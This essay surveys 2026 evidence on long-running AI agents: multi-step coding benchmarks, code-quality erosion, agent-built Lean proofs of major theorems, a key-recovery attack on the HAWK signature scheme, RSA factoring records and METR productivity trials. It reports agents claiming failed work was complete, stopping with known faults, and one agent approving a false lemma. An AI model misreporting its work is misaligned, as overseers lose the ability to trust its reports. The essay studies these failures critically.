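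The failures show that remembering a program isn't enough to rebuild it. The successes are less conclusive, because a model can remember how a program works without being able to recite its code. For instance, it might know how gotree stores a tree and implement the same design with different names or in another language. A check for matching text would miss this. MirrorCode requires some programs in Ada, which few programmers use, and *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents build software in MoonBit, a new language. Using an unusual language makes it much harder to copy code line by line, but it doesn't stop a model from reusing a design it remembers.

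The same doubt applies to the compiler. Carlini calls it a "clean-room" implementation because the agents had no internet access, but programmers normally use the term for work by people who have never seen the original's source code. The code for GCC and many smaller compilers is public, and textbooks explain how to write one, so Opus 4.6 almost certainly learned a lot about compilers in training. A human expert would have too, and that wouldn't be considered cheating, but it makes the compiler better evidence of how agents handle a large job of a familiar kind than of how they would design something new.

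## Multi-step SWE and SlopCodeBench: agents extending their own code

The goals of the gotree and C compiler projects stayed the same throughout. Most software keeps changing as users ask for new features and standards change, and programmers have to fit each change into the existing code. Carlini's agents struggled with this late in the compiler project, when new features kept breaking old ones. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this by having agents extend their own earlier work over a series of requests.

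### A chain of dependent steps

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks, each a sequence of 5 to 15 requests on one code base. Each request, or step, has a time limit of two to four hours. The agent starts each step with the code it left after the previous one, even if that step failed. Hidden tests grade the new work, and in most tasks they also check that earlier features still work. A run solves a task only if it passes every step in full.

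Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving the task in 18.5% of its runs, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.8%. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Each model attempted each task four times, and Opus 5.5 solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once. On each of 38 tasks, all 36 runs by the nine models failed.

One chain follows Ethereum, a blockchain that changes its rules through upgrades called forks. The agent first writes a tool in C that executes Ethereum transactions, then updates it for 13 later forks, with two hours for each. The table shows half of the steps.

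| Step | Fork | Main additions | Runs that passed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frontier | The basic machine, with its instructions and fees | 15 |
| 2 | Homestead | A new call instruction and signature rules | 16 |
| 7 | Istanbul | A hash function and new fee rules | 15 |
| 9 | London | A base fee for transactions | 10 |
| 12 | Cancun | A new transaction type and temporary storage | 6 |
| 13 | Prague | Advanced cryptography and another transaction type | 3 |
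| 14 | Osaka | A signature check and new limits on fees | 6 |

If an agent's code charges the wrong fee for a basic instruction in the first step, every later fork that keeps the instruction inherits the mistake, which alone can make that fork's tests fail. Inherited mistakes could explain why the number of passing runs hardly changed over the first seven forks, although each fork added something different. But the number would also have hardly changed if about four strong models usually passed and the other five usually failed.

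The drop at the end is probably due more to difficult new requirements. A run can also fail an earlier step and still pass a later one. Only the three runs that solved the whole chain passed Prague, so three of the six that passed Osaka had failed Prague, the step before it.

In a run on PDAL, a library for processing 3D point data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that the program returned "not a number" where the documentation required 0. It kept the fault because the code inherited from the previous release had it too, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

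### How errors compound

If an agent passes each of ten steps with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes the chain with probability $p^{10}$. An overall rate of 18.5% would then require

$$p = 0.185^{1/10} \approx 0.84$$

or 84% success per step. Even a fairly reliable agent would therefore fail most long chains.

Opus 5.5 passed only 56.8% of its steps. If steps were independent, that rate would give it about a 1% chance of completing a chain of eight, the median length. It completed chains much more often than that because its successes were concentrated in some runs. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure.

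Inherited errors would produce this pattern, but so would differences between tasks and models. An agent that finds one step of a hard task too difficult will probably struggle with the next, even if it starts from correct code. Separating the two causes would require starting the agent at each step from a correct solution to the earlier steps. Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment for future work.

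*SWE-Milestone* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that leading models of the time scored over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when they had to keep developing the same code base. The models could still add features, but they increasingly failed to keep old ones working.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) had agents make the same changes to either code that agents had previously modified or the developers' own version. When the agents' version already failed some earlier tests, only 1.9% of attempts ended with all tests passing, compared with 23.7% from the developers' version. When it still passed all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. Errors carry forward, and most of the harm seems to come from broken behaviour rather than from code that is hard to work with.

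### Stopping early

More time would not obviously have helped the agents in Multi-step SWE, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Six of the models typically left well over an hour unused.

Zeng and colleagues had a model classify the agents' final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a missing feature or a failing check but stopped anyway. Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed steps, a higher share than most. But 26% of the steps it reported as complete, with no shortcomings, failed the hidden tests.

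Agents often stopped once their own tests or the public ones passed. In a task to build a program that lays out web pages, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Two of the public tests covered this kind of layout, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. If an agent misreads a specification and writes tests based on the same misreading, those tests won't catch the mistake. In successful runs, agents more often checked the program against something independent. In one such run, on a task to build an encryption protocol, Opus 5.5 found and built an established test suite, then fixed the bugs it exposed.

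### Measuring the decline in code quality

Multi-step SWE grades what a program does, while SlopCodeBench also measures how the code is written. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems with 196 stages, or checkpoints, in total. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no tests and no record of its previous session.

In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later specifications add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. The first specification doesn't mention these additions, so the agent has to choose a design without knowing about them. If it builds the first version entirely around Python text, it will have to rewrite much of that version later.

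The benchmark uses two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complicated functions. It gives each function $f$ a mass of

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

where SLOC is the number of lines of code and CC, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function. Each "if" normally adds one path. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, they also have a total mass of 200, and erosion is 0.5.

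On a problem called forge, Opus 4.7 began with a main function of 38 lines and 13 paths. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and 92 paths. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. They also measured 473 Python projects written mostly by people. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the human projects. Hobby projects scored about as well as famous ones, so the difference probably doesn't come just from comparing agents with the best programmers. The finding that agents' code erodes five times faster than the human projects' code is less certain, because it compares an agent's checkpoint with the interval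 between two sampled changes in a project's history, and the two could involve very different amounts of work.

No model solved a whole problem. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* lists newer results. A checkpoint counts as solved here only if the program also passes all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Effort setting | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
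| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | $7.91 |

For Astra and Opus 5.5, the higher setting produced less eroded code but made little difference to the number of checkpoints solved. The two Opus 5.5 results differ by only three checkpoints out of 196. Newer models have barely improved on GPT-5.5's solve rate. However, the scoring is strict, because one missed edge case at the start can make every later checkpoint fail. Opus 5.5 passed the core tests, which cover what the specification explicitly asks for, at more than 70% of checkpoints.

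Instructions can also improve the code. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is better than the human average. But its solve rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and such instructions usually did not stop quality from declining over successive checkpoints.

Erosion has so far been a poor predictor of whether an agent's next change will work. It had almost no correlation with success at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). Chains of three to eight checkpoints may be too short for bad structure to do much damage, or agents may work well enough with code that people would find unpleasant.

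### The case against unattended agents

Dex Horthy, founder of the developer-tools company HumanLayer, argues that agents left alone for long enough ruin a code base. Agents imitate the code they find, so one bad choice leads to more, and ordinary tests don't catch poor design.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, Horthy describes running four agent setups on six SlopCodeBench problems with 30 checkpoints. Fable and Sol each solved ten checkpoints, and two runs of Kimi K3 solved eight and seven. Horthy acknowledges that the sample is too small to be conclusive.

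HumanLayer also let lightly supervised agents develop its own software for three or four months. They produced 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, including an extremely complicated system of four communicating processes, and the company abandoned all of it. The failure of a real project is evidence that a benchmark can't provide. But the team left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover, and didn't compare the result with that of a team that cleaned up as it went. HumanLayer sells tools that keep people involved in agents' work, so Horthy also benefits if the argument is right.

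Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* that many reported successes are "silent failing", in which an agent fails, declares success and builds its next task on the error. The post gives no figures. It also overstates its case by saying that Anthropic's C compiler didn't work, since the compiler could build Linux despite its faults.

Multi-step SWE provides much better evidence for Gorman's argument than the post does. Agents reported success in about half of the steps they failed, and steps that followed a failure rarely passed. But Opus 5.5 disclosed problems in most of its failures, and two of its runs completed all 14 Ethereum steps. Failure rates for current agents, however high, also can't establish Gorman's further belief that nobody will ever achieve reliable long-term autonomy with this kind of technology.

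### Separating building from testing

If agents judge their own work poorly, a harness could have another agent judge it. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Harness-of-Harness* with a loop of three roles, using the same model for each.

1. A planner reads the requirements and the last test report, then chooses a small set of repairs and new features.
2. A developer, the only role allowed to change the program, makes the changes and tests them along the way.
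3. A tester examines a fixed copy of the program that it can't edit, and writes a report for the next planner.

Anthropic has used a similar division between planner, generator and evaluator for coding sessions of several hours.

The reported average gain after three loops is 52%. It combines nine relative gains on three different scales, each measured against a single pass by an ordinary agent.

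| Benchmark | Measure | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameCraft-Bench | Quality of a game, out of 100 | 49.6 to 71.5 | 26.9 to 49.0 | 42.2 to 58.8 |
| FrontierSWE | Comparisons won against other setups | 44% to 71% | 25% to 44% | 35% to 64% |
| ProgramBench | Hidden tests passed | 60.4% to 66.5% | 45.3% to 57.6% | 35.8% to 52.7% |

On ProgramBench, where the score is simply the share of hidden tests passed, the strongest model gained 6.1 points, or 10%.

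Some of the gain comes from doing more work. When Yan and colleagues let an ordinary GPT-5.5 agent continue for three passes on the games, it scored 58.2. The full loop scored 71.5 with about a third more tokens. The structure also helps, since two loops scored 64.8 with fewer tokens than the ordinary agent used.

Testing explains only part of that. The loop was already 10 points ahead after one pass, before any test report had reached a planner. Withholding the reports from later planners lowered the final score by 6.3 points.

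In a longer trial, GPT-5.6 Sol spent several days building a first-person shooter with one five-minute mission. People intervened only to restore network or API access. By the 70th loop, the tester had recorded 81 problems, and the agents had fixed 65 of them. The agents had to reopen 17 after a later change broke something that had worked. The tester caught these regressions, which are the kind that worry Gorman, so the next planner could deal with them.

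This partly answers Gorman's criticism. The developer no longer decides whether its own work is finished, but the tester is the same model reading the same requirements, so it may misread them in the same way. Any problems the tester missed are not among the 81. Horthy's criticism is still largely unanswered, because Yan and colleagues scored the finished programs and did not measure how easy the code would be to change. Their agents also had the full requirements from the start. A stronger test would run the same loop on Multi-step SWE, where new requirements arrive at every step and the hidden tests are independent of the agents.

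## Fermat's Last Theorem, HAWK and RSA-896: long projects with checkable results

When a team of agents writes both software and the tests for it, it can misread the requirements in both. Some work in mathematics and cryptography can be checked more independently. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the two primes, and an attack on a signature scheme either recovers the secret key or doesn't. Several projects in 2026 had checks like these and produced results that mattered to specialists.

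### What a proof checker guarantees

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. According to Anthropic, experts had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or an agent has to write out every step, including those a human reader would find obvious. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Translating an ordinary proof into this form is called formalisation. Most projects start from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that human experts have checked.

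The kernel can't tell whether the statement is the one the author meant. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write the theorem as

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

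In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it does, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

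Readers also need to know what a proof assumes. An author can leave a gap marked with the placeholder `sorry`, or add an unproved claim as a new axiom. The kernel might also contain a bug that lets it accept an invalid proof, and Lean has had at least one such bug. Running the proof through a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk, because an invalid proof would have to pass both.

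### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Buzzard's project has funding until 2029, by which time it aims only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s. In August 2026 the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng tried to have Claude formalise the whole proof. Dozens of agents running a research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 finished it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

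The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs.

1. An agent posts a statement, and other agents usually check that it is true as written.
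2. An agent splits the statement into smaller ones and proves that it follows from them. At the top of the tree, the argument is roughly that a counterexample to Fermat would define an unusual curve, that this curve must correspond to a certain kind of symmetric function, and that no such function exists.
3. Other agents search the tree for open statements that are ready to work on. Each statement and each proof has its own file, so many agents can work at once without editing the same code.
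4. When Lean has accepted proofs of all the smaller statements, the platform marks the larger one as proved.

According to Anthropic's timeline of the project, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by telling the agents to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon. The agents followed a published account of Wiles's proof, so they didn't have to discover the argument. They also adapted 106 files from two human formalisation projects, including Buzzard's.

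Lean would never accept a proof of a false intermediate statement, so one couldn't corrupt the final theorem, but it could waste days of work. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement in one branch, corrected it and finished the branch less than three hours later. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it held, and another found a counterexample by computing a case. The agents were also poor at predicting how long the work would take. They estimated weeks for one step that took two hours and 16 minutes.

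Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so its "proved" mark didn't cover the whole project. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as one Lean project. That build would have failed if the final theorem had relied on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A comparison tool confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement written with Mathlib alone, and a second kernel accepted the entire proof. Buzzard also compiled the code, on a 96-core machine that Anthropic provided after his own ran out of memory.

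These checks leave very little doubt. The final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, so a mistake in one of the agents' many new definitions can't have weakened it.

### What the Fermat proof cost, and the code it left behind

The agents wrote about 6 billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists its newer model at $40 per million output tokens, and at that price the output would cost about $240,000. This estimate is probably too low, because Fable 5.1 was more expensive and the estimate leaves out the tokens the agents read. Carlini's compiler agents read about 14 times as many tokens as they wrote.

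Smaller proofs cost much less. Anthropic says its researchers formalised Vinogradov's three primes theorem, another well-known result in number theory, in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions.

The Fermat code has faults like those that SlopCodeBench measures. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the code, and Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project. Moving to a slightly newer version of Lean changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. The agents also proved several famous theorems only in the special cases that the Fermat proof needed, so mathematicians can't cite the code as a proof of the general results.

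None of this makes the theorem less certain, and a finished proof doesn't need new features as a commercial program does. These problems matter more if people want to build on the code. In October, less than two weeks after OpenAI's release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would probably do "lasting damage".

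### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

Anthropic later had 1,000 agents, running an early version of Fable 5.2, produce the proof again. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents took 28.7 hours, wrote a third as many output tokens as the first run and produced a proof one seventh as long. They worked without Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes.

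They did have a considerable head start. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), along with the definitions those statements used and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. With the milestones, they could skip much of the planning that the first team had to do. In the summary at the top of its launch announcement, Anthropic says only that the new models formalised the proof "in 30 hours", which makes the run sound more independent than it was.

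The speed came largely from the number of agents. A thousand agents running for 28.7 hours total 28,700 agent-hours, while even 100 agents working around the clock for 11 days would total 26,400. Wang and colleagues found that one team of 100 did worse than ten small teams, but a formal proof suits a large team unusually well because any agent can safely build on a lemma that Lean has accepted. Hardware was a more immediate limit for Martin and colleagues, who ran 100 agents on one shared machine and had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

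### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which form several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

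Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematical work, and includes the blueprint that Axiom gave the agents at the start. People therefore had a larger part in this project than in the first Fermat run.

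The work exposed many mistakes in the published proof. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing assumptions, but the agents and the people directing them also had to repair parts of the argument. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the literature. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its proof was wrong. The Lean version proves it another way. The project also produced a new result in group theory.

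It is harder to be sure that Axiom's final statement is the right one. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes only arithmetic, but stating the classification theorem requires defining every group on the list, and Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups. According to Xena, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

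That evidence is stronger against definitions that are too narrow than against ones that are too broad. If the definitions had left out a sporadic group, the statement would be false and Lean would have rejected every proof. A definition that is too broad might escape notice. In the extreme case, if one family included every finite group, the theorem would be trivial. A less obvious mistake of this kind could leave a theorem that is true and hard to prove but weaker than the real one. Experts can rule this out by reading 5,600 lines, which is far less work than checking 15,000 pages.

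### An attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message came from a particular sender. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

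HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently until the agents found one. This reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but users would need keys twice as long for the original level of security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

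Two agents found the key idea together. One gave up on it as infeasible, the other worked out how to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

The result was easy to check because the attack runs from start to finish. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

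Anthropic's second result from the same period was much harder to check. Mythos Preview found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, but even the improved attack would take far too much computation to run, so nobody could test it by recovering a key. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Cryptography Engineering (2026) describes the two results as "very different in quality".

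### Two RSA records in 16 days

RSA is an older system for encryption and signatures. Its public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor that product can compute the private key. Researchers measure progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers, and from 2020 the record stood at 829 bits.

PostQuantum.com reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026 with the company's Devin agent. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number, RSA-896, with Claude. In both cases, agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs and used otherwise idle machines. Anyone can check either result with one multiplication.

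The agents did engineering work here and did not find a new factoring method. The number field sieve is the fastest known method for factoring numbers of this size on ordinary computers. By its standard formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes roughly seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, so faster hardware and well-adapted software could plausibly account for the record. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs in data centres.

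### A new proof: the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

The mathematicians behind Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification had left agents a proof to follow. Nobody had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs:

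$$\text{Inf}_i(f) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\big)^2$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses the example

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping $x_3$ changes it by 0.1, for an influence of 0.01. Flipping $x_1$ changes it by 0.2, but only when $x_2$ is 1, which happens half the time, so its influence is $0.2^2 / 2 = 0.02$. The conjecture is that if a polynomial has degree $d$ and variance $v$, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, however many bits there are.

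This matters for quantum computing because, by an older theorem, if a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question by reading its input $T$ times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can simulate it by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value into the polynomial and repeating until the polynomial barely varies. If there is always an influential bit, the number of reads grows only as a fixed power of $T$. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer such questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The result doesn't affect the quantum algorithm that threatens RSA, because that algorithm relies on a hidden pattern in its input.

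The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research system with a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day of the run, which Lean accepted, and later improved the result twice. Experts at Stanford and MIT have since written a shorter account for human readers, which lets people check the proof too.

The proof builds on techniques from several human researchers. Four people at Stanford had settled what the conjecture predicts for a special class of quantum algorithms in August 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have proved the full conjecture within some years. He also doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model inside it.

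### What the models added to human work

| Project | Duration | Agents | Cost | What people did | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | 11 days | Dozens | 6 billion output tokens, about $240,000 at Fable 5.2's price | Stated the theorem and set priorities | Lean, a comparison tool and a second kernel |
| Fermat, second run | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | About 2 billion output tokens, or $80,000 at the same price | Supplied 60 statements and 47 proved lemmas | Lean and an automatic grader |
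| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Dozens | – | Supplied a blueprint and directed the agents | Lean |
| HAWK | 60 hours | A team | About $100,000 | One researcher managed the project | Running the attack |
| RSA records | – | Coding agents | – | One researcher worked on each record | Multiplying the factors |
| Aaronson-Ambainis | Proof on the third day | Several copies of one model | – | Built the research system | Lean and expert readers |

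The Fermat run lasted longer than the HAWK project and produced far more text, but there was less risk that the problem had no solution. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half" compared with discovery. That is fair, although the agents also had to build a great deal of mathematics that Mathlib lacked. A correct proof was already known to exist, and the agents had a rough outline of each part. For HAWK, the useful kind of symmetry was known, but not whether the agents could find one. PSI's system had relevant techniques to draw on but no guarantee that they would be enough.

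The Fermat run is therefore the best evidence here that agents can keep a very large project consistent for days. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is better evidence than the Fermat run that they can find a new idea. In both cases the agents could use Lean to check their work at any time, unlike the models that METR asked to design useful experiments.

### How many attempts failed?

A valid proof is valid however many other attempts failed, so selective reporting doesn't weaken the results themselves. It does affect what they say about the next project. If an attempt costs $C$ on average and succeeds with probability $s$, the expected cost of a success is

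$$\frac{C}{s}$$

At $100,000 per attempt, a success like HAWK would cost $200,000 on average if half of the attempts worked and $2 million if one in twenty did. Nobody outside the companies knows which success rate is closer to the truth.

Anthropic discloses some failures. It says the early Fermat attempts broke down and contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. In the AES project, the model at first kept responding that no improvement was possible and later proposed switching to another cipher. A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to keep looking for something worth publishing. Anthropic also lists weaker results, including gains of less than tenfold against three other systems, but doesn't say how many ciphers its agents attacked without success.

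OpenAI's October release includes 722 papers but not the number of problems its models failed to solve. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture wasn't among the solved problems. "Surely they tried it," he writes, and wonders whether it was so much harder than the ones that were solved. If OpenAI did try, the failure became visible only because another company succeeded a few weeks later. PSI says it set its system to work on related open problems after the proof, and its announcement describes improvements to the same result.

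A model's score on a fixed list of problems reflects its failures as well as its successes. Anthropic has worked with academics at three universities on one such list, CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that anyone can use to test a model.

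## METR's productivity studies: how much agents speed people up

In the projects described so far, agents did nearly all of the work. In an ordinary job, people use agents for some tasks and do the rest themselves, so the time they save also depends on how long they spend instructing the agent, waiting for it and correcting its work. A model's time horizon can't show how much time people save, which METR has tried to measure since early 2025.

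### The trial of early 2025

Several earlier studies counted output, such as lines of code or pull requests, and found that AI raised it by 14 to 51%. But a programmer can raise either count without getting more done, by writing wordier code or splitting one change into three pull requests. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) instead fixed the tasks in advance and measured how long they took.

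METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The code bases averaged 1.1 million lines and had strict standards for contributions.

1. Each developer lists real issues in their own project, splitting up any that would take more than two hours, and forecasts how long each would take with and without AI.
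2. A simulated coin flip decides, for each issue, whether the developer may use AI.
3. The developer does the work. If the coin flip allows AI, they can use any tool they like, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. Another developer usually reviews the pull request. The first developer makes any changes and reports the total time spent.

The measure is the percentage change in average time:

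$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. $S$ was +19%, so an issue that would take two hours without AI took about 2 hours 23 minutes with AI allowed. The simple average times differed by 34%, but the coin flips happened to allow AI on slightly harder issues, judging by the developers' forecasts. The researchers corrected for this.

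Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6).

### Why AI slowed them down

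Screen recordings showed that developers with access to AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reading its output. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five.

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best.
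- They reported that AI did worse in large, complicated code bases.
- They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. For example, a maintainer may know that users depend on some odd behaviour that the documentation never mentions.

Inexperience with Cursor seems a less likely cause of the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they had about the same slowdown as the others. The developers who were new to it showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours. The study was too small to show how much any one cause contributed.

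The models in this trial are now well over a year old, and Becker and colleagues expected more reliable ones to speed up even these developers. They also thought that AI might already have helped a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured speed remains more relevant than the 19% slowdown, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

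### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

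Both estimates from the second trial suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because developers had some control over which tasks entered the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

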